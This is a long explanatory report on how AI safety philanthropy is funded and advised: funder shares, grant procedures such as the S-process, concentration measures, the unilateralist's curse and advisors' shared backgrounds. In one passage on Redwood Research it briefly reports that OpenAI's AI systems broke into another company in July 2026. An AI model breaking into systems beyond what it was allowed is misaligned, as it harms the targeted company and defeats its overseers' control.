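# Shared backgrounds and conflicts of interest among the people who advise on AI safety funding

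## Who decides which AI safety work is funded

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. Its best-known branch, AI alignment, works on building systems that do what their designers and users intend. Companies, governments and universities pay for some of this work. Philanthropic donors fund much of the rest, including the salaries of independent researchers, the running costs of nonprofit research groups and policy organizations, and training programs for newcomers. The whole field spent roughly $9 million in 2017. In 2025, one funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million.

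Many of the donors and their advisors come from two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and explicit reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its followers give heavily to cheap, proven health programs in poor countries and to the prevention of rare catastrophes, and many of them count a disaster caused by AI among these. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Forbes India's *Change agents* traces their interest in AI risk to their embrace of EA, though Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

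The rationalist community is the social and intellectual circle that grew up around LessWrong, a website for essays on reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the site, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations to work on alignment. Many rationalists and effective altruists live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many people belong to both groups, but not everyone does. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who publishes on LessWrong and has repeatedly advised on AI safety grants, does not consider himself an effective altruist and has criticized the movement at length.

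### The funders and their money

Eleven philanthropic funders and platforms account for most of the visible giving. The table lists each one's approximate AI safety funding as of August 2026, in millions of dollars, and the number of full-time staff it has for this work.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 | 70 | Program staff |
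| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 | Donor advisors, for several wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 | Program staff |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 | Program staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 | 8 | Recommenders, for Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 | Evaluators whom each funder selects |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Program staff |
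| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 10 a year | no forecast | 1 | Fund manager |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 | Regrantors |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 | Program staff |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | about 3 a year | no forecast | 1 | Fund managers |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the total in 2025 and will supply about 56 percent in 2026.

All the numbers are estimates, and some are rough. Coefficient Giving's $400 million covers only the public grants of two of its funds, so the true sum is probably higher. The forecast for Longview comes from doubling its first half-year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $30 million is the middle of a range of $20 million to $40 million, which includes separate 2026 rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Those rounds were planned at $2 million to $4 million each, which leaves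 $14 million to $28 million for the main round. The forecasts also depend on share prices. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, told other grantmakers in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that he suspects donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI companies.

Some money also appears twice in the table, so its eleven rows are not eleven independent sources of funding. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund passes some grants through Manifund. The clearest case is Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share evaluators. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, listed the tentative backers of its first round: $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others match it, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million from the LTFF, and the rest from smaller or anonymous donors.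 The LTFF's contribution therefore appears in two rows, and Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also supply money behind other rows, would provide more than half of the platform's first round.

The table leaves out governments, universities, the AI companies' own research and some smaller foundations. The largest comparable public program is the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had more than £27 million (about $34 million) by February 2026, close to what SFF recommended in 2025, and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The total includes £5.6 million of private money from OpenAI, which stated that its contribution would not influence the selection of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI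 commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In the United States, Open Philanthropy similarly provided $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024.

Good figures for the companies' own spending are much harder to find. A rough calculation from 2023 put the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at $32 million a year, assuming each had between 5 and 40 people. That was almost half of what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety the year before, and the companies have grown greatly since. The same calculation put university spending at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on how much ordinary computer science is counted as safety research. Companies also support outsiders in kind. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per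 project in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Among foundations, Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures jointly run *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth around $10 million.

So Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic grants is a good deal larger than its share of all AI safety spending. The philanthropic share is usually the one that matters to nonprofits and independent researchers, because they cannot get money from companies' internal research budgets.

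### The people who advise

Few of the people who steer this money own it. "Advisor" is a convenient word for all of them, but their positions differ.

Program staff work for a funder. Coefficient Giving has about 70 working on AI safety, or one for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026. By the same calculation, the OpenAI Foundation has one for every $125 million. Donor advisors work for people who want help with their giving. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs strategies for major donors and directs most of its money by recommending grants to them, though it also runs its own funds. Fund managers choose grants for a pooled fund such as the LTFF, to which anyone can donate.

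Recommenders evaluate applications for one round of SFF and then step down, unless the fund invites them again. Twelve people served in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Nine of them agreed to let the fund publish their names. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders. Outsiders cannot check the unnamed recommenders for ties to applicants. Three of the six named in 2024 returned in 2025: Nell Watson, Irene Solaiman and Mowshowitz. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists and rationalists read, served in 2024 and announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help again in 2026.

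Regrantors have the most discretion. A funder gives each of them a budget, and they choose which grants to make from it. Manifund works mainly this way and can make a grant within days. At Lightcone Commons, a "direct grantor" can fund a project immediately and may later recover the money. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next full round awards to that project goes back into the grantor's budget.

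One person can hold several of these positions, so counting positions overstates how many people are involved. Caleb Parikh, for example, heads the LTFF and is managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also put money into Lightcone Commons. He is one of the platform's evaluators as well.

### One application, three procedures

Suppose two researchers request $150,000 for a year's work on detecting when a language model conceals its reasoning. How much they receive depends on the proposal's merits and on the rule the funder uses to combine several opinions into one amount.

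The two researchers might never submit an ordinary application to Coefficient Giving, because its staff find most grants through their own research. It also has open calls, such as *Project Tailwind*, from September 2026, which invites founders to start ambitious safety initiatives. Alexander reported in *Open Thread 451* that it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, far more than two researchers need for a year. Grants to established groups can be larger still. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

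A program officer asks questions about a proposal, sometimes over weeks or months, and then recommends or declines it. The funder has published what it considers in AI governance proposals: the applicant's theory of how the work will lead to the intended result, track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness, and the scale of the request. Staff weigh these "holistically", without points or fixed weights. In its letter turning down the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, Open Philanthropy cited doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and an "especially high bar" for lobbying organizations, but gave no score and did not say how high the bar was.

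Critics of this method want a written rubric, like those public agencies use for homelessness services, so that applicants know the standard and officers cannot drift toward their own preferences. Defenders often reply that applicants can game explicit targets. For example, a lobbying group that earned points for meetings in Congress could schedule hundreds of useless ones. The critics answer that a rubric can also score the quality of meetings, and that officers could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing. The defense seems stronger for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance what success will look like, than for lobbying or training, where the results are easier to list. With or without a rubric, an applicant to Coefficient Giving depends heavily on the judgment of a few people and has little way to tell which consideration decided the outcome.

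The LTFF specializes in small, early projects, with grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000, so the two researchers are typical applicants. Under the procedure the fund described in 2023, one fund manager acts as principal investigator for an application, assesses its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores. The fund pays for the project if the average score exceeds a threshold. Each manager scores by their own principles, without a shared list of criteria, and the fund regards that variety as an advantage. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million.

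Suppose one manager is keen on a proposal (+5), one is lukewarm (+2) and one is doubtful (+1), for an average score of 2.67. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, so the proposal would have passed in either period. That summer, with donations short and applications unusually good, the fund raised the threshold to 2.9, and the same proposal would have failed. Scores far from the threshold carry little information, because managers don't choose the exact number carefully when an application is plainly good or bad. The fund has since shrunk and is in transition, so its present practice may differ.

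SFF uses a more elaborate method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Some details in the outline below come from a 2021 round, and others come from the 2025 and 2026 rounds.

1. The applicants fill in one form, which also requests a Speculation Grant, a quick advance. Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the "speculators" who approve these requests. More than 95 percent of the applications that past rounds evaluated had received such a grant, so in practice the speculators decide who gets a full hearing.
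2. Tallinn picks the recommenders from a list of candidates. He aims for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and leaves part of the choice to chance.
3. The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest. In 2021 a conflicted recommender could answer questions about an applicant but could not join the discussion or fund it.
4. Each recommender draws a value curve for each project they evaluate: how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars would be of any use, and how steeply the value falls in between.
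5. The group meets several times, with software that picks out the sharpest disagreements for discussion. Members revise their curves until a deadline locks them.
6. Tallinn states how much he values deferring to each recommender, which determines how much money each one steers. In 2021 the most influential recommender directed about twice as much as the least.
7. The software plays out the spending. A stand-in for each recommender takes turns giving $1,000 to whichever project offers that recommender the most value for the next dollar, counting what the project has already received, until the money runs out.
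8. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

An example shows the effect of the seventh step. Suppose the two researchers are again assessed by a keen, a lukewarm and a doubtful recommender, who value the first dollar given to them at 10, 3 and 1 on an arbitrary scale. Each recommender's valuation falls in a straight line to zero at $150,000, and each can always find another project worth 5 per dollar. The keen recommender's stand-in funds the researchers until the next dollar is worth only 5, which happens when 10 × (1 − x/150,000) = 5, or x = $75,000. The other two stand-ins contribute nothing because their valuations start below 5, so the researchers receive $75,000 through one recommender's support alone. A panel that averaged the three curves would give them nothing, because the average starts at 4.67.

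By the same arithmetic, researchers can get a larger grant by asking for more. If they persuade the adviser who favors them that they could make some use of $300,000, the line falls half as fast and the grant doubles to $150,000, which is what they originally needed.

The 2025 results include grants whose recommended funding came almost entirely from a few enthusiasts. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organization, was recommended for $1,014,000. Of that, $1,002,000 came from the three members of one specialized panel, $12,000 from the six members of the main panel, and nothing from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves. The zero does not prove that the average recommender disliked the project, since money from enthusiasts lowers the value of the next dollar for everyone else.

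Whether that is a strength depends on how well founded the enthusiasm is. The method protects unusual projects that a committee would vote down, but nobody except the funder can stop a grant they think is harmful. The recommenders also work fast. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had exceeded the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application: "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

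Lightcone Commons, which the rationalist organization Lightcone Infrastructure launched in July 2026, keeps the value rankings but drops the turns. Participants who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants it to have $100,000 and another $150,000, they share the first $100,000, and the one who wants more pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Funders can rank evaluators as well as projects, and can bring their own evaluators. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to win funders' trust but also a reason to recommend spending over saving.

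### Four separate concerns

Critics of this system tend to complain all at once that too much money comes from one place, too many advisors know each other, too many grants go to friends, and advisors share too many blind spots. These four problems often occur together, but each can exist alone, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. Suppose a single billionaire pays for all alignment research and divides the budget among twenty evaluators from different countries and professions, who have no connection with any applicant and whose mistakes are unrelated. All the grantees would still lose their income if the billionaire lost interest or money, and better evaluators would not change that.

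If funding came from twenty donors of equal size, it would no longer be concentrated, but all twenty might hire advisors from the same university course and the same circle of friends. This similarity among advisors in background, social ties, training or beliefs is called homogeneity. It matters when it bears on the question the advisors have to judge, but it need not produce shared mistakes. For example, if the projects are software tools and each advisor commissions a separate test from a different laboratory, the advisors' common education is unlikely to push their verdicts in the same direction.

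A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could influence, or appear to influence, an advisor's official judgment. For example, a fund manager who scores an application from her husband's research group has a conflict even if her score is exactly right, because the conflict comes from her relationship to the applicants. In a field with many donors and a varied set of advisors, a mistake in her score may affect only that one grant. The usual remedies are recusal, which means withdrawing from the decision, and disclosure, which means making the relationship known.

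Correlated error occurs when several evaluators are wrong about the same projects in the same direction. It can arise even without a dominant donor or friendships among the evaluators. Suppose dozens of donors employ advisors who have never met, come from different fields and have no stake in any applicant, but who all start from the same screener's star ratings. If the screener misjudges a project, the advisors are all likely to misjudge it too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Lightcone Commons shares one feature of this example, since its staff give each application an initial rating of one to five stars before the evaluators read it, though the evaluators are free to ignore the ratings.

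## Dependence on one dominant funder

### How concentrated the money is

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share, which for Coefficient Giving was about 72 percent of visible philanthropic grants in 2025. Economists who study monopoly usually square every firm's share and add up the squares, which also accounts for how the rest is divided. For grants, the sum is the probability that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. Based on the 2025 estimates for eleven funders, that probability is 0.54.

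The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. It is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration, so ten equal funders score 10. AI safety scored 1.8 in 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 raise it to 2.6. While one funder supplies 72 percent of the money, the score cannot rise above 1.9 however many small donors join, because the square of 0.72 is already 0.52.

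These estimates have large gaps. Counting Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants would raise its share, but the list of funders may be incomplete, and adding missing funders would lower it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, while the eleven funders' total was only $554 million in 2025, after a year of fast growth.

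The 2026 forecast is even less reliable. It assumes that Coefficient Giving will provide $1 billion for AI safety. But Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that the organization is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, and it has reserved half of that for global health charities (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The other $1 billion has to cover AI safety as well as farm animals, pandemics, scientific research and several other programs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time building new organizations that could absorb more money later. Manifund has published newer estimates, which add funders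 such as Astralis ($100 million) and lower Longview's forecast to $200 million.

| Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, original estimates | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2025, if Coefficient Giving really gave $500 million | 76% | 1.7 |
| 2025, if many small donors bring the total to $750 million | 53% | 3.4 |
| 2026, original forecasts | 56% | 2.6 |
| 2026, Manifund's newer forecasts | 54% | 3.0 |
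| 2026, newer forecasts, but Coefficient Giving stays at its 2025 level | 32% | 5.3 |

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in every row, but it is uncertain whether it still gives more than all the others combined in 2026. The last row is probably too low and the two above it are probably too high, because nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows how it will divide the second billion.

### Whether anyone could replace the main funder

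In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, proposed a different test, based on whether any other funder could supply most of a grantee's budget if its main funder withdrew. If none could, he considers the field over-concentrated, however many funders it has. He thinks many organizations that depend on Coefficient Giving, in AI safety and elsewhere, have no such alternative funder.

Lewars founded Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm, and manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year and that he would like to grow to $50 million or more. Both would gain if donors spread their money more widely. He discloses this conflict and asks readers to discount his argument accordingly. Much of his evidence comes from global health, so whether it applies to AI safety needs to be checked separately.

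The result of his test depends on the grantee. An independent researcher who needs $150,000 a year could in principle replace Coefficient Giving with almost any funder on the list. Redwood Research could not easily do so. Apart from Coefficient Giving, only Longview gave the whole field at least $36 million in 2025, the size of Redwood's single grant. If that grant covers three years, a replacement would have to find about $12 million a year, a third of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees. The OpenAI Foundation will soon have enough money, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's systems after they broke into another company in July 2026. That would make the foundation an awkward funder for Redwood.

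It also matters how many grantees lose their funding at once. Other funders could probably support one mid-sized organization whose program officer had turned against it. They could not have supported all of Coefficient Giving's grantees in 2025, when those grantees received $400 million and the other funders had a total of $154 million. According to the newer forecasts, the other funders will give about $850 million in 2026, which would fund those grantees at their 2025 level and leave about $450 million for everyone else.

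Coefficient Giving's recommendations go mostly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Groups that Good Ventures supports often got 80 percent of their funding from it. Good Ventures stays out of some areas. By one rough estimate, groups in those areas had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money and had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

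### What dependence does

Lewars first argues that one program officer, deciding under uncertainty, can close an organization, and that staff plan around this. He reports sitting in strategy meetings where someone asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars is an interested party, and his anecdote alone would be weak evidence, but the funder has acted on the same worry. In 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, agreed to loosen its ties with EA Funds, the organization that ran the LTFF. The hoped-for benefits that calebp listed in *EA Funds organisational update* included making people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and making EA Funds feel less beholden to it.

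He then argues that no one corrects a dominant funder's blind spots. He thinks capable people hedge against one another's mistakes better in separate organizations than in one office. Coefficient Giving, for example, admits that it was slow to see that more capable AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. Coefficient Giving's technical grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The smaller fund limited the damage, but it had raised only about $30 million in its first three years and could not make up a shortfall of that size.

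Lewars's next premise is that a single funder's reputation and assets are a single point of failure. The precedent is the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which vanished when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Its loss did great damage even though it was a much smaller part of the field than Coefficient Giving is now. Donors can also withdraw without a scandal. Warren Buffett pledged most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation in 2006, and many people admired him for not building an institution of his own. He has since excluded the foundation from his legacy, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year giving for the first time. Lewars does not claim that worries about concentration drove Buffett's decision, but the example shows that a large foundation can itself depend on one person who changes his mind.

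Lewars also doubts that one organization can handle every size of grant. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 seed grant need different deadlines, checks and tolerance for failure. He would prefer a pipeline in which seed funders pass successful projects to mid-sized funders, and the largest funders support what has worked. This premise fits AI safety less well than global health, because AI safety already has small funders and Coefficient Giving has shown that it can change its methods. It made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, averaging under $800,000, after simplifying its approval process.

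Finally, he compares the funding market to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A dominant funder decides which problems are worth evaluating, and smaller funders and would-be founders follow its lead. The comparison is imperfect, because a monopsonist profits by pushing prices down and a foundation gains nothing from underpaying its grantees. But in both cases, sellers make what the one buyer wants. Berger seems aware of the danger. His letter described a trap in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors.

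### Separate funders with shared money

Lewars proposes having more large funders. He asks donors to imagine two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient Giving has doubled in size and one in which there are two funders like it, and he prefers the second. That would help only if the two were separate, and funders in AI safety are often not clearly separate from one another.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) grants budget. The LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. Her supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head. calebp announced that the chair would step down and that a different board member would take over the advisory meetings. He also announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1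 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund.

Even with the match, the LTFF would still get two thirds of its income from Open Philanthropy. It expected about $120,000 a month from the public, which would bring $240,000 from Open Philanthropy, and it wanted to spend about $1 million a month. But other donors now controlled how much Open Philanthropy gave, and Open Philanthropy would not match contributions from anyone who already gave more than $20 million a year to the field. The fund's judgment became more independent than its funding, though calebp promised only that it would decide some cases differently from Open Philanthropy, not that it would set out to differ.

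Three years later, the LTFF's managers stepped down and closed it. According to *Closing the LTFF*, they will direct up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where several of them are or may be evaluators. The rest will go toward starting a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. With applicants' permission, the managers also copied almost all pending LTFF applications into the Lightcone round. An applicant might therefore see the old LTFF, its successor and Lightcone Commons as three funders but meet some of the same people at each.

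Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also supply much of Lightcone's first round, so the platform offers little protection if either man loses interest. It can still add independent judgment, because each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can join, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. If Moskovitz's $5 million follows people who would never have worked at Coefficient Giving, his giving will draw on two different opinions about what to fund.

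Longview is more independent because its grants come from its own donors, who would still have their money if Coefficient Giving closed. Coefficient Giving did pay some of Longview's early operating costs, and the two organizations support many of the same causes.

### The costs of having more funders

Lewars concedes that new foundations would probably make worse grants at first. They would lack Coefficient Giving's experience, and several organizations cost more to run than one. They would also compete for the few people who know how to do the job. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease, Berger told Smith. AI companies also compete for the same people, offering salaries that can reach millions of dollars a year.

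He answers that the loss is temporary and the gain in resilience lasts. That is plausible if AI safety has decades to build its institutions. But many of the donors expect extremely capable AI within a few years, in which case a temporary loss of quality could fall in the years that matter most.

A related objection is that new foundations will hire from the same pool of people and so won't add different opinions. Lewars replies that talented people exist outside effective altruism, and points to the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Their experience is valuable for global health, but few of them can judge a proposal to detect deception in a language model. A new AI safety foundation would have to look elsewhere, for example in academic computer science or computer security.

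When there are several funders, two of them may also each write a large check to the same organization without knowing about the other, and avoiding that takes time. Lightcone Commons deals with the problem by making co-funders split the cost. Funders outside it have to talk to one another, as Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation do, but then each may start to adopt the other's opinions.

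### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to having several funders is that a harmful project needs only one of them to approve it. For example, a lobbying campaign might be so clumsy that it turns legislators against AI safety, and each funder might have a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. A single funder would then fund it 10 percent of the time. With five funders deciding independently, the chance that all five decline is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one funds it is 41 percent. With N independent funders who each have a probability p of making the mistake, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

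Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants to do good and estimates a project's value with unbiased random error. The problem arises because the most optimistic person decides. If a project's harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single decision-maker approves it about 16 percent of the time. In a group of four, where any member can act alone, at least one approves it about half the time.

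Lewars takes this objection seriously but replies that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen large funders, and that fifteen is much safer than hundreds. The formula supports him only if mistakes are rare. If each funder has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project is 14 percent with fifteen funders and 63 percent with a hundred. If each has a 10 percent chance of error, it is 79 percent with only fifteen.

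He can use the same arithmetic to make a better defense, because the most optimistic funder also funds good projects that the others have missed. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 good projects and 10 harmful ones apply, that there is enough money for all of them, and that each funder misses a good project 40 percent of the time and funds a harmful one 10 percent of the time.

| Who decides | Good projects funded, out of 90 | Harmful projects funded, out of 10 |
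|---|---|---|
| One funder | 54 | 1 |
| Five funders, each acting alone | 89 | 4 |
| Five funders, by majority vote | 61 | 0.1 |

Moving from one funder to five gains 35 good projects and lets through 3 more harmful ones. This is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than about 11 times as much damage as a good one does good. That seems unlikely for most research grants, since a failed grant usually just wastes money. It is much less clear for political campaigns, or for research that could help someone build a dangerous system.

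The figures also hold only if the funders' mistakes are unrelated. If all five had the same opinions, they would fund exactly what one of them would, and the extra good projects and the extra harmful ones would both disappear. Similar advisors therefore offer some protection against the curse, but they also reduce the benefit Lewars hopes for.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each act alone should restrain themselves by sharing what they know, demanding a higher expected value before acting, or holding a vote. A vote does better than a single funder in both columns of the table, but it leaves 29 good projects with no other funder to ask, which is the dependence Lewars wants to end. It makes sense to vote only on projects that could hurt people outside the grant, and to let funders act alone on ordinary research.

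One of the rules Bostrom and colleagues examine lets only the tallest member of the group decide, so Lewars is not quite right that none of the paper's remedies puts a single decision-maker in charge. In the model, this rule works almost as well as more sophisticated ones. But Bostrom and colleagues dislike it because nothing protects the group from that one person's errors, a concern Lewars shares.

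The curse also depends on people trusting their first impression. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a more reflective person would reason that their decision matters only if everyone else has declined, and that if everyone else has declined, they have probably missed something. Suppose fifteen funders, whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, judge a project that is as likely to be good as bad. If each follows their impression, a bad project finds a backer 99 percent of the time. In the equilibrium that the essay derives, a funder with a favorable impression acts only about 15 percent of the time. The chance that a bad project is funded then falls to about 43 percent, but about 18 percent of good projects go unfunded. Firms bidding in US federal auctions seem to reason this way, and people in jury experiments do so to some extent, but nobody appears to have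 tested whether grantmakers do.

One reason not to suppress lone enthusiasts altogether is that, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, though such successes may simply be easier to remember than the failures. Coefficient Giving was once a lone enthusiast itself. Berger told Smith that when it began funding AI safety in 2015, people found the choice really weird.

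### How Coefficient Giving has responded

Coefficient Giving had accepted much of this diagnosis before Lewars wrote. In an October 2025 appeal for more funders, it described its share of the field as concentrated and asked others to correct its blind spots. It also claimed it could usually point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures gives to AI safety.

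Part of that advantage comes from grants that Good Ventures won't make. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, are a poor fit for it and do better with money from recognizably conservative donors. Another part comes from grantees who want less than half of their budget from any one donor. Coefficient Giving says that when someone else gives such a group a dollar, Good Ventures can give it about a dollar more. The true gain is less than double the outside donor's money, because the matching dollar would otherwise have gone to another project. The appeal includes no calculation for the 2-to-5 range, and Coefficient Giving was looking for donors to advise. Still, it is an unusual claim for a dominant funder to publish, because it implies that the same dollar does more good when someone else gives it.

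In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programs into funds that other donors can join. It presented this as a return to its original purpose of serving many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that wealthy people are often reluctant to build a foundation and a strategy from scratch, and that she wanted to offer them something they could join. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $200 million through the organization in 2025, over twice the 2024 total. Little of this has reached AI safety so far. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health.

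If more of it does reach AI safety, funding will be less concentrated in the strict sense, because it will come from more people. Grantees would then be less exposed to Moskovitz losing his fortune, but no less exposed to a program officer's mistake, since the same staff would be advising on a larger sum. Coefficient Giving has partly taken this into account. In 2025, when its staff were advising more than 20 individual donors in the field, it told AI safety donors that it usually advised them on their own giving instead of pooling their money. It also refers some of them to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

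Berger expects new AI wealth to make his organization, Coefficient Giving, less central. At a public discussion in July 2026, recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he predicted that new donors would defer to groups like his for "well under 50 percent" of their giving, partly because about half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. (Asterisk, a magazine, disclosed that it receives funding from Coefficient Giving.) He did not expect "an overwhelmingly dominant role", and noted that Coefficient Giving was only about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025. That comparison covers all philanthropy, but within AI safety, Coefficient Giving would still supply about a third of the money in 2026 even if its giving did not grow.

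## Advisors with the same background and social circle

New donors may soon reduce Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding, but the advisors they hire could closely resemble the ones who choose grants now. Advisors can be similar in several different ways, including where they live, whom they know, how they trained, what careers they have followed, and what they believe about the risk from AI, though critics tend to describe them as one homogeneous group.

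### Five kinds of similarity

Advisors who share a background often share a social circle too. A student who reads about alignment may move to the Bay Area, make friends there, take a job at a safety organization and later become a grantmaker. But the two similarities lead to different mistakes. Two imaginary pairs of advisors illustrate the difference. The first pair shares a house in Berkeley, but one housemate thinks experiments on today's language models are useful for alignment and the other thinks only new theory will help. In the second pair, one advisor lives in Nairobi and the other in Toronto. They have never met and have no friends in common, but they learned about alignment from the same few authors.

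| Similarity | Housemates who disagree | Strangers who read the same authors |
|---|---|---|
| Where they live | Same | Different |
| Whom they know | Mostly the same | Different |
| How they trained | Could be either | Same |
| What careers they followed | Could be either | Could be either |
| What they believe about AI risk | Different | Probably the same |

Suppose two advisors who are housemates assess a pair of researchers who want $150,000 to detect when a language model conceals its reasoning. Both advisors have heard from a friend that one of the researchers abandons projects halfway. If the rumor is false, both will underrate him, and asking the second advisor adds nothing on that point. But they will still argue about whether the method could work, and one may catch a flaw the other missed.

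The strangers haven't heard the rumor, so they look at the researcher's record. But their favorite authors may have taught them both that any model able to conceal its reasoning could also defeat a test for concealment. If that is wrong, both will reject a good project for the same bad reason. They may also feel unusually sure of their verdict, because they seem to have so little in common.

Hiring advisors in more countries would make them less likely to rely on the same gossip, but they could still have formed their views from the same reading. A shared belief isn't always a problem, since it may be true and the people who hold it may still disagree about plenty. One member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that they had believed since 2010 that superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it under conditions like the present ones. The same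 person described plenty of disagreement among colleagues about which grants were good enough to recommend. People who agree about the danger still have to judge whether a particular training course or lobbying campaign would reduce it.

### A census of careers

The most systematic evidence is a 2025 review of grantmakers' careers by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. He read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the people who choose AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. All five had turned down his organization, which then stopped operating because it could not pay its staff. He published his results without individual names and sent the funders a draft a week in advance. Several corrected factual errors, but by his account none explained how it could judge political work without political experts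 on its staff.

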